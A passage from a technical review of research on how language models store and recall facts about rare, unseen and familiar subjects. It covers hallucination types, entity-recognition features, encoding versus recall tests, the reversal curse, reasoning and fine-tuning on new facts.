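Here $x$ is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's name, and the columns of $V_{\text{top}}$ are the directions that $W_{\text{down}}$ amplifies most. For example, a matrix with only two directions might stretch the first by 3 and leave the second at the same length. If only the first counts as a top direction, the input $(0.8, 0.6)$ has a ratio of 0.64 and produces an output of length 2.5. The input $(0.6, 0.8)$ is equally long, but its ratio is 0.36 and its output has length 2.0.

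Cheang and colleagues report the ratio at the layer where the norms for unassociated hallucinations differed most from those for correct answers. In both models, this ratio was significantly lower for subjects of unassociated hallucinations than for subjects of associated ones. They conclude that the models had learned enough during pretraining about the subjects of correct answers and associated hallucinations, but not about the subjects of unassociated hallucinations.

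The result is what we would expect if that were true, but a low ratio can't distinguish a subject the model has barely learned from one it has never seen. Suppose that a matrix stores Obama's birthplace strongly and Brenda Johnston's weakly, after a few exposures:

$$W = 3\, v_A k_A^{\top} + 0.2\, v_B k_B^{\top}$$

Here $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the activation vectors at the two names, and $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the vectors for the two birthplaces. Suppose $k_A$ and $k_B$ are orthogonal, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are orthogonal, and all four vectors have length 1. If we count only the most amplified direction, Obama's ratio is 1 and Brenda Johnston's is 0. But $Wk_B = 0.2\,v_B$, so the matrix still returns her birthplace weakly. A person whose activations are orthogonal to both $k_A$ and $k_B$ also has a ratio of 0, but the matrix returns nothing for them. The top directions mainly reflect what the matrix does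 for common inputs, and a fact with few exposures may well lie outside them.

The choice of layer and matrix also limits the result. A layer picked for its large norm gap is likely to show a larger difference in overlap than a typical layer. The second matrix acts only on the first one's output, and the first matrix largely determines which neurons respond to a name. The ratio doesn't measure how strongly those neurons respond, because it divides by the length of $x$.

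Even a better measurement of this kind would leave the cause uncertain, because Cheang and colleagues grouped the questions by the model's behavior and had no counts from its training data. Some people in the unassociated group may have appeared often in that data but without the fact in question, while others may have appeared with the fact and the model failed to recall it. The groups may also contain different mixes of questions about parents, spouses and birth dates. A stronger test would use a model with searchable training text, such as OLMo. It would compare, at every layer and for every MLP matrix, people with similar names who appear in that text zero, one, ten or a hundred times.

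### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a more specific sign that a model recognizes a name. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that other researchers had trained to rewrite a model's hidden states as sums of a few meaningful directions:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b$$

The directions $d_j$, often called features, come from a large fixed list, and $b$ is a constant vector. For any one hidden state, most of the activations $a_j$ are zero.

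They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and later repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they then calculated how much more often it was active at the last token of known names than of unknown ones, and the reverse. To find features that worked across entity types, they scored each feature by the type on which it did worst.

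The best features, which were in the middle layers, separated known from unknown entities across all four types. In the smaller Gemma model, the unknown-entity feature was active for "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". These names consist largely of familiar parts, so the model must have detected that the combination was unfamiliar.

Like Cheang and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by the model's answers, so a lucky guess could make an obscure city count as known. But they also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which are much closer to unseen subjects.

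| Share of the new songs that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features evidently respond differently to old and new entities, but they are far from perfect detectors. In the smaller Gemma model, at least 41% of the new songs activated neither feature. Some of the titles may also have appeared in the training text, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, and a new song can easily share a title with an old one.

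The tokens in unfamiliar names are often hard to predict, so the features might only be responding to surprising text. The researchers checked this on a large sample of web text and found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between the features' activations and the probability the model had given to the token.

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers added the feature directions to its hidden states (steering). They used the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, which sometimes refuses to answer questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it refuse almost all of 100 such questions, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them only slightly, though in one case it led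 the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the other models, and in Llama the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals at all. The experiment shows that these directions can control refusals, but it is less clear how much they do so in normal use, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states they changed.

Steering also affected the attention heads that extract facts from the subject. These heads normally attend more to known entities, but adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to entities the model knew. The reduction was significantly larger than with a random feature in nine of ten comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and in all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it was significantly larger in only one, though the second-best feature did better.

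This makes unassociated hallucinations harder to interpret. If a model treats a name as unfamiliar and therefore extracts less from it, the name will have little effect on the answer even if its hidden state contains some of the right information. Cheang and colleagues' sorting method can't distinguish this case from one where the hidden state contains nothing useful.

Researchers tracing the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's assistants, found a related mechanism. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when the assistant has to answer a question, and general features for names activate a feature for unknown names. Features for famous subjects, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this default. By changing the features directly, the researchers could make the assistant invent answers about unfamiliar subjects or decline to answer questions about familiar ones.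 This account comes from a few cases where the tracing method worked well, and the method often fails. But together with the Gemma results, it suggests that models represent unfamiliarity partly through an active signal.

Such a signal is compatible with the argument that training stores nothing for an unseen subject. A feature that is active for thousands of unfamiliar names contains no information specific to Brenda Johnston. A model can learn to respond to unfamiliar names in general from the rare names it has seen, even if it has never seen hers.

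### Exact counts, averaged over relations

None of these experiments include exposure counts, so they can't show how many exposures it takes for a subject to start looking familiar. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did count exposures in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, but they studied a different property of the hidden states.

They looked at whether a model computes a relation in a simple, consistent way. If $s$ is the hidden state at the subject in a middle layer and $o$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object, they tried to approximate the whole computation in between as

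$$o \approx Ws + b$$

with the same $W$ and $b$ for every subject in the relation. To find $W$, they calculated how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$ and averaged the result over eight examples. They then used this map to edit a subject's hidden state so that the model should give another subject's object, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

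They compared these scores with counts for 24 relations. For two OLMo models, they reconstructed the batches of training text, up to 2 trillion tokens, and counted every sequence that contained both the subject and the object. They did this at eight stages of training. For GPT-J, they used counts from its whole training corpus.

A relation's causality score correlated strongly with how often its subjects and objects had appeared together ($r = 0.82$), and less strongly with how often the subjects had appeared at all (0.66). This agrees with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that how often a model sees the particular fact matters more than how often it sees the subject. Scores were reliably above 0.9 once pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J, and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. This held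 both early and late in training. This is only a correlation, though, and common relations, such as a country's largest city, may be easier to represent for other reasons.

These thresholds are much higher than the number of exposures a model needs to recall a fact. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score for that relation was 44%. But the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of the stars when given five examples in the prompt. Some stars' names may reveal their constellation, but that probably doesn't explain all the correct answers. A model can evidently produce many facts about rare subjects without representing them in this simple form.

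Merullo and colleagues averaged both the scores and the counts over each relation, so their results don't show what the hidden state of one rare subject looks like. They also tried to estimate training counts from hidden states, and the results suggest that this would be hard to determine. Using measurements of how well the linear maps worked, they could predict how often an object such as "The Beatles" appeared in the training text to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their predictions of how often a subject and object appeared together were barely better than always guessing the average. Individual predictions could also be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the method estimated 5,826 with Prince William as the subject and 131 with Prince Harry.

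### A name can be present without any facts

Some results seem to show that models represent unseen subjects quite well. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tried to recover a whole name from the hidden state at its last token. For this to work, if the model splits "Mandelbrot" into four tokens, the hidden state at the last one, "t", would have to contain the other three.

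In one study, researchers took names from news sentences and extracted the hidden state at each name's last token. They fed this state back into the same model, along with a second vector trained to make the model write out the name. They tested nine models from the Pythia and Phi families, with up to 7 billion parameters. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. When the input also included the original sentence, the best score rose to 93%.

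To check whether this ability was specific to names, the researchers repeated the test with random three-token sequences from the same text. The best model reproduced only 9% of these without the sentence and 19% with it. Models therefore seem to treat names as units, which fits the evidence that early layers combine the tokens of a name.

Whether a whole name could be recovered from its last hidden state depended more on how often the name appeared in the large public corpus used to train the Pythia models than on how many tokens it had. That state was often enough for frequent names, but for less common ones the model usually had to copy the name from the sentence. Failed attempts often produced a similar name. "Guenther Huber" became "Peter Huber", the Chinese city of Wenchang became Changsha, and "Kim Pan Keun" became another Korean name, "Lee Dong-kook". The hidden states seem to have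 kept the general kind of name when they lost its details, although some of the information about the kind of name could have come from earlier words in the sentence.

Morand and colleagues conclude that models can represent and handle any name, including those they never saw in training. Their evidence is mainly the high score when the sentence is available, and they don't report separate results for names with a count of zero. The conclusion is still plausible, because a model can copy "Brenda Johnston" from a sentence without any weights that training has adjusted for her. It only needs general machinery for finding where a name begins and repeating its tokens in order.

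This can be true even if the model has stored no facts about the person. In the earlier sum $b + j + p$ for the hidden state at "Johnston", only $p$ was specific to this pair of names. Attention and the early layers can produce a distinct $p$ for a pair that never appeared in training. That $p$ is enough to tell Brenda Johnston apart from Brenda Smith, and later layers can use it to refer back to her in a long text. To state her birthplace, the model also needs an MLP matrix $W$ for which $Wp$ points towards the right city, and training only produces such a matrix from text about her.

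Another experiment by Morand and colleagues supports this distinction. When they replaced the hidden state at the last token of a name with an average over all its tokens, the model reproduced more names correctly. With the original hidden states, a linear map trained on 50 landmarks could predict the country of 74% of new ones, but averaging made these predictions worse. If the name and the facts about the subject were the same information, both results should have improved.

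### Strong associations that lead to false answers

Associated hallucinations show the opposite mismatch, where a model has plenty of information about a subject but still answers falsely. Suppose Obama's pathway adds 3.0 to the score for Chicago and 2.6 to the score for Honolulu, because the training text mentions him with Chicago more often. If the words "was born in the city of" raise the scores of all cities equally, Chicago scores 0.4 higher, and the model favors it over Honolulu by about 60% to 40%. To answer correctly, the model must also extract the city that goes with his birth. If this step adds 1.0 to Honolulu's score, Honolulu scores higher. The pathway is equally strong in both cases, so its strength can't indicate whether the answer is true.

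Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with compressed subject vectors, and these models made similar mistakes. Most of their errors were true facts about the right subject but for the wrong relation. A false statement that appears often in the training text could also create a strong pathway to a false answer. An unreviewed forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes the model confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering with the model's features for familiar entities still worked on this false association.

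Such errors are hard to detect from inside the model. Cheang and colleagues tested several detectors meant to separate false answers from correct ones. The table below gives their scores on LLaMA. A score is the probability that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
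|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every detector did well on unassociated hallucinations and much worse on associated ones. On the unassociated ones, page views alone scored 0.87 without any access to the model, and the hidden states at the subject scored only slightly higher. A detector that reads those hidden states may therefore mostly be measuring how famous the person is. Such a detector is useful for spotting questions about subjects the model has learned little about, but it does little to identify false answers about subjects the model has learned well.

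The study traced one such error in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a researcher's name. The model seems to have treated the name as familiar, which suppressed its default refusal, and then named a paper that the person hadn't written. Recognizing a subject is evidently not a reliable sign that a model has stored the particular fact.

Fine-tuning a model to refuse has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 others it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 28% of those that led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of new questions it would have answered correctly. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for new questions of that kind only to 33%. Associated hallucinations made up about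 29% of false answers in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular one, so training a model to refuse when a subject seems unfamiliar would mainly prevent errors about obscure people.

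## Is a rare fact missing from the weights or only hard to recall?

When a model gives a false birth date for an obscure politician and her name hardly influences the answer (an unassociated hallucination), the weights may not contain her birth date, or they may contain it in a form that a plain question doesn't bring out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models had encoded nearly all of the facts, including most of the rare ones, and most of their errors were failures of recall.

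### Separate tests for storage and recall

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. According to one article, three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has encoded this, Calderon and colleagues give it the article's text up to the word "bassist" and let it continue. Chat models tend to answer questions better than they continue documents, so in a second test the researchers give the model the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The text before the answer is typically about 100 words long.

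To test recall, they leave out the article and ask four short questions. In two of them, they ask for the bassist in different wordings. In the other two, they reverse the question and ask which band Paterson formed with the others. Multiple-choice versions of these four bring the total to ten questions per fact.

Each model answers every question eight times, and another language model marks the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade is

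$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tests with the source text, and as recalled if the grade is above 0.5 on all four short questions. The encoding tests never let the model write out reasoning before it answers, because it might then work out a fact that it hasn't stored. The recall tests run both with and without reasoning.

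### What the models had stored

The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
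| Gemma3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, the fifth whose pages had the fewest views, with popular facts, the fifth whose pages had the most. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Overall, it could therefore directly recall about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones. Encoding rare facts as often as popular ones would raise the rare total by only about 3 points, while recalling the encoded ones as reliably would raise it by about 20. The recall gap was also larger than the encoding gap in nine other models, but not in the three smaller Gemma3 models, which had encoded far fewer facts.

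Larger Gemma3 models encode more facts and directly recall a larger share of the facts they encode. The 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to encode 23%. Of the facts each model had encoded, the smallest model directly recalled about 6%, and the others 24%, 37% and 47% in order of size. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger size mainly improves encoding and doesn't necessarily improve recall, because the share of all facts that a model encodes but can't recall is higher in the largest model than in the smallest. But the smallest model encodes so few facts that this share can't be high.

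The two definitions also exaggerate the difference between encoding and recall. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass at least one of two tests, as encoding requires, 99% of the time, but all four, as recall requires, only 66% of the time. It would seem to have a recall problem even though every test was equally hard for it. Real answers are not independent, but the stricter standard still affects the results. GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when it had to pass all four questions, and 82.9% when only the two direct questions counted, so about half of its apparent recall failures were on the reverse questions alone.

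For the remaining 17%, still a considerable share, GPT-5 can complete the fact within the source text but can't reliably answer a direct question about it.

### Facts tied to one passage

Allen-Zhu and Li showed how this can happen in a controlled experiment in 2023. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography, always in the same order, starting with the birth date and ending with the employer and the city of work. Each biography was repeated hundreds of times in training, and the model learned to predict the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

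The model answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the person's name in the biographies. It got 33% of those right. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better, and neither did models fine-tuned with many different settings. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wordings and shuffled sentences. Rewording alone raised it to 41%, and shuffling the original sentences five ways raised it to 70%.

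To see how varied training text changed the model's hidden states, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear classifiers to predict each attribute from those states at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one wording per person, the classifier could hardly predict the employer until the token just before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. In the model trained on five shuffled biographies per person, a classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared.

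The first model had apparently learned to predict a person's employer from the whole passage before it, which gave their birth date, birth city and university. In terms of keys and values, it stored the employer under a key that comes from that whole passage. The fact is in the weights, but the person's name alone doesn't retrieve it. A short question produces a different hidden state, which may overlap too little with the key.

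Real subjects can easily be in this position. If dozens of websites copy the same paragraph about a minor band, the band appears many times in the training data but in only one wording. However, real training data also has some advantages over this experiment. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave varied biographies to only some of the people, the model became much better at answering questions about the others. Text about famous subjects may similarly teach a model to attach facts to names in general. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people into the initial training also helped. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

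Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found a similar gap in Llama 3.2 3B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on one biography for each of 10,000 invented people. It answered 35.9% of new questions correctly when it was trained on the biographies first and on questions afterwards, compared with 74.7% when the two were mixed. With two-stage training, accuracy fell from 79% for the birth date, the first attribute in the biographies, to 16% for the employer, the fifth. The model still reproduced the biographies well, so forgetting doesn't explain the difference. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but it suggests that general pretraining doesn't fully remove the problem.

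### Questions in reverse

In a related failure called the reversal curse, a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't recall A when given B. For example, a model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where the band Oasis played their first gig, yet fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct direction and 74% in reverse.

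The two-fact matrix has the same limitation. Multiplying it by Obama's vector returns Honolulu's, but it would need a separate term to turn Honolulu's vector into Obama's.

Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the association in both directions. When the models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. They reason that if a model can recognize the right band but can't name it, the problem must be recall.

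A correct multiple-choice answer is good evidence that the model has stored the fact in some form, but the reverse association may still be missing, because the options supply the subject. If they include Love and Money, the model can retrieve Bobby Paterson from that name and match him to the question. This requires only the direct association, from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson.

This also affects the gap between rare and popular facts. Half of the recall questions are reverse questions, which require the model to produce the subject's name, and an obscure name is probably harder to produce than a famous one. Part of the 21-point gap in Gemini-3-Pro may therefore come from reverse questions alone.

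### What reasoning adds

When reasoning models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest, adding 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones in Gemini-3-Pro.

Calderon and colleagues found that with reasoning, these models also became right more consistently. Greater variety among the eight answers can't explain this, though it could make at least one of them more likely to be right. The Gemma3 models with at least 4 billion parameters had no such training and were only instructed to reason. In those models, reasoning made at least one right answer more likely but consistently right answers rarer.

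A model might also deduce an answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely, because the questions need no chain of deductions and the benefit depends so much on encoding. But they acknowledge that a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it. The comparison also includes few unencoded facts for the strongest models, about 40 for Gemini-3-Pro and about 100 for GPT-5.

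Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause more directly in *Thinking to Recall*, using models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 questions, most of which asked for a single fact. In all three models, reasoning made it more likely that at least one sample was correct, and in one case it nearly doubled the share of questions with a correct answer.

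When Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning was replaced with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy on a single answer still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Real reasoning scored only slightly higher, at 27.9% and 56.9%. Some of the gain could come from being in reasoning mode, but the long filler worked better than a single "Let me think.", so the extra length evidently helped. At every extra token, the model runs all its layers again and can draw on hidden states from the earlier tokens. On one set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

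The content of the reasoning also matters, especially across many samples, where filler never matched real reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. It did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. This fits the idea that related names produce new hidden states, which can activate pathways that the question alone didn't. In their example, the model could name the tenth king of Nepal once it had a list of the first nine. But that question involves counting, so it is more obvious why a list helps there than why it would help with a birthplace.

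Reasoning can also mislead the model. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, but only 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

### Answers that show up in the hidden states

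If a model has stored an answer that it doesn't give, its hidden states might favor that answer anyway. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If none of the samples matched the recorded answer, they added it by hand. They then measured knowledge of a fact as

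$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

With two correct answers and five incorrect ones, there are ten pairs. If the correct answer scores higher in eight of them, $K$ is 0.8.

The scores came either from the model's output probabilities or from a linear classifier applied to the model's hidden states as it processed a question together with a proposed answer. The classifier ranked answers better in all three models, with an average relative improvement of 40%. The improvement was 57% in Gemma but only 14% in Llama.

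In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Chance can't explain this, because there were usually many wrong answers to beat. But the classifier is given the proposed answer, so it measures recognition, as the multiple-choice tests do. The right answer was also the only candidate added by hand rather than produced by the model, and the classifier may have relied on that difference. Taken at face value, the 9% accounts for about a sixth of the questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. For the rest, the right answer may have left a weaker trace in the weights, or none.

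Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave PopQA questions to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, without showing them the right answers. When a model was about to begin a wrong answer, they used a trained probe to check whether its middle and later layers favored the first token of the right answer over those of up to eight other answers to questions about the same relation. The probe found this in 27% to 31% of failures. A control probe trained on random labels reached 10% to 15%, about the rate expected from picking one of nine candidates at random. Some of the difference may come from guesses based on the subject's name.

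Ruscio and Thompson's stronger evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly with one prompt format and wrongly with another. They took the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and copied it into the failing one. This produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, while a hidden state from a different question did so in at most 12%. Copying only the outputs of the late MLP layers worked in 50% to 90% of cases. For these facts, the weights contain enough to produce the answer, and a superficial change to the prompt can stop the model from giving it. But they found only 18 to 45 such prompt pairs per model, and the method can't be used on a fact that no prompt brings out.

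### How much "encoded" shows

These findings make it likely that some rare facts are in the weights but hard to recall. They don't establish that frontier models have stored 95% to 98% of facts in general, or of rare facts.

One problem with the encoding test is that its source text, a hundred words about the subject, can help a model infer a fact as well as retrieve a stored one. The text about Love and Money gives little indication that the bassist is Bobby Paterson, so a correct completion there is strong evidence of storage. The evidence is weaker for the question about which institution received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024, because a model might well guess the American Museum of Natural History from a description of a famous fossil.

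Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that can't be guessed, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma3 model encoded only 14% of the facts, so the answers aren't obvious from the text alone. But a stronger model can infer more from the same text. Running the encoding test on pages about subjects that first appeared after a model's training would show how much inference contributes to the results.

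The choice of facts also favors high scores. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could test small models too. They used Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to prioritize it in training data, and they took facts from the opening paragraphs, which other websites probably copy most often. A fact from a little-read page may therefore appear in the training data many more times than its page views suggest.

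The results are not evidence about unseen subjects such as Brenda Johnston, because even the subjects of the least-read Wikipedia pages have been written about.

The study also tested only the models' outputs, because outsiders can't inspect the weights of Gemini or GPT-5. It ran the same behavioral tests on the open Gemma3 models. Correct completions show that the information is available somewhere in a model, but not whether the MLP layers store it, or whether it is linked to the subject's name or to a longer passage.

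### Why smaller models seem to know less

Cheang and colleagues concluded that LLaMA-3-8B had learned too little about the subjects of its unassociated hallucinations. This is compatible with GPT-5 encoding nearly all the facts it was tested on, partly because the models differ in size. Gemma3 failed to encode 57% of the Wikipedia facts at 4 billion parameters and 35% at 12 billion, so a model with 7 or 8 billion would probably miss a large share too. Total capacity may not be the limit, at least by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for facts seen about 1,000 times in training.

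Cheang and colleagues also asked about family members and birth dates, which may rarely appear in the training text, while Calderon and colleagues asked only about statements that appear in a Wikipedia article. Kandpal and colleagues' accuracy figures by document count don't separate missing facts from facts that a model failed to recall, so they can't show which was more common.

The studies also measure different things. Cheang and colleagues measured how much a person's name affects the answer to a plain question, while Calderon and colleagues' encoding test measures whether a model can complete a statement in its original context. A name can have little effect on the answer even when the model can complete the statement. For example, the model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person could complete nearly every biography, but its hidden states at a person's name contained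 almost nothing about the employer. Its wrong answers about employers could easily have counted as unassociated hallucinations in Cheang and colleagues' test, although the same facts would have counted as encoded in Calderon and colleagues' test.

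## Can a subject missed in pretraining be added later?

Developers can add facts after pretraining by training the model further or editing its weights directly. If earlier exposure matters, a new fact about Obama should be easier to add than the same kind of fact about Brenda Johnston. The two-fact matrix gives no reason to expect this difference. It returns nothing for her vector $(0,0,1)$, so one added term can store her birthplace without competing with an older answer. But a real model also needs early layers that turn her name into a distinctive vector, and later layers that extract the right fact. For Obama, pretraining has already produced the weights for both steps.

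### More training on familiar subjects

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied continual pretraining, which is further next-token training of a finished model on new documents. They used OLMo 7B and two Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. From the Wikipedia part of OLMo's pretraining data, they chose 50 people and 50 places, half of them mentioned very often and half less often. For each person or place, they collected its own article and the 99 articles that mention it most, then replaced these with their January 2025 versions. They trained the models on the resulting 9,171 documents for ten epochs.

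After each epoch, the researchers asked ten questions about each person or place and measured recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer. The results below are for OLMo under the basic training method.

| Epoch | Perplexity | Recall, all (%) | Recall, more frequent (%) | Recall, less frequent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 41 | 49 | 33 |
| 2 | 8.28 | 45 | 55 | 35 |
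| 4 | 8.05 | 41 | 50 | 32 |
| 6 | 7.89 | 39 | 49 | 30 |
| 8 | 7.76 | 38 | 48 | 29 |
| 10 | 7.65 | 35 | 43 | 27 |

The 1-billion-parameter Llama model kept its gains over ten epochs of training on the full set of documents. When the researchers trained it for 100 epochs on just the 100 main articles, recall peaked at 37–38% in epochs 3 to 5 and then fell to 20–23%, even though the model kept getting better at predicting text. A developer who watched only the training loss would therefore have picked the worst version.

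Some of this decline may come from the model failing to answer in the required form, rather than from forgetting particular facts. After ten epochs on the full set, the same Llama model scored 27% on a three-option test of social reasoning. Guessing would give 33%, so the score suggests that such failures were common.

Mousavi and colleagues call a subject's earlier frequency the strongest predictor of whether a model learns and keeps the updated facts. They report that models learned about frequent subjects briefly and then forgot, and learned little or nothing about infrequent ones. This result depends heavily on their threshold, which counts a subject as learned once its recall reaches 60%. In OLMo, the average frequent subject started 11 points below that threshold and the average infrequent one 27 points below, so equal gains would move many more frequent subjects past it. Average gains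 were often similar. At its best, the small Llama model gained 12 points on frequent subjects and 11 on infrequent ones. When the training method limited how far OLMo could change in each epoch, it gained slightly more on infrequent subjects (9 points) than on frequent ones (7 points).

The infrequent group is also far from rare. Each member appears in at least 1,000 documents, and the group includes Michelle Obama and Rafael Nadal, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare subjects. It also can't show how well MLP layers take up new facts, because the MLP weights never changed. The model was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. Here the additions went only to two kinds of attention matrix.

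When the researchers put the relevant article in the prompt, OLMo's recall rose to 64% for frequent subjects and 61% for infrequent ones. The questions about infrequent subjects were evidently not much harder when the model could read the answer.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model didn't know

Fine-tuning on questions and answers allows a more direct comparison between facts a model already knows and facts it doesn't. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first sorted facts by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, knew them. They gave the model each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they took the model's single most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong and as highly known if all ten of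 the most likely answers were right, with two categories in between. By this standard, 36% of the facts were unknown and 24% were highly known.

They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets that mixed known and unknown facts in different proportions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it answered every training question correctly, so its weights could hold the new facts.

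By then it had become worse at questions it hadn't been trained on. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to accuracy on these questions:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

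The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known ones fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8%. After equally long training on highly known facts, accuracy on those facts was 98.4%, so the length of training didn't cause the drop. Training on unknown facts also hurt answers about relations absent from the training set.

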